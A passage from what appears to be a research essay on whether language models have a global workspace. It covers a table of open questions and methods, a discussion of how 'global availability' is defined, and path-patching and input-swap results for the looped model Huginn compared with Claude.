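| Do open models keep writing in Spanish after a language swap? | The same edit, at the same positions and strength, in models of different sizes |
| Does the J-space hold who did what to whom? | Edits across several layers, with a control swap that works |
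| Do contents of different kinds share the same routes? | Path patching for each kind of content |
| Must a content reach every module, or only many consumers? | A choice of definition |
| Does the system need separate modules? | A choice of definition |
| Does it need internal loops? | A choice of definition |

Suppose path patching showed that "China" affects 300 of a model's 2,600 later components, and that those components support speech, reasoning and planning. Dehaene and Naccache could count this as global availability because the model can use the content in these ways. Someone who requires broadcast to every module could accept every measurement and still deny that the content is globally available. Finding another 100 components that use the content would not resolve the disagreement unless both sides first agreed on a list of modules.

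A model can meet a structural requirement for a workspace, such as having loops, without showing strong evidence that it uses its contents broadly. Wang and Reid tested Huginn, a model that runs the same four layers sixteen times for each token. Concepts stayed readable through all sixteen cycles, which looks like the sustained activity that workspace theorists describe in the brain. But Huginn receives its original input again in every cycle. When the researchers replaced this input partway through, the final answer changed in all 30 trials and the old answer faded from the readout within about two cycles. This means Huginn was mostly recomputing the content rather than retaining it. It also failed to name any of 97 concepts that the researchers inserted, and swapping the unspoken step in two-hop questions worked in only 5 of 90 cases. These results are weaker evidence of broad use than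 those for Claude, which has no such loops.
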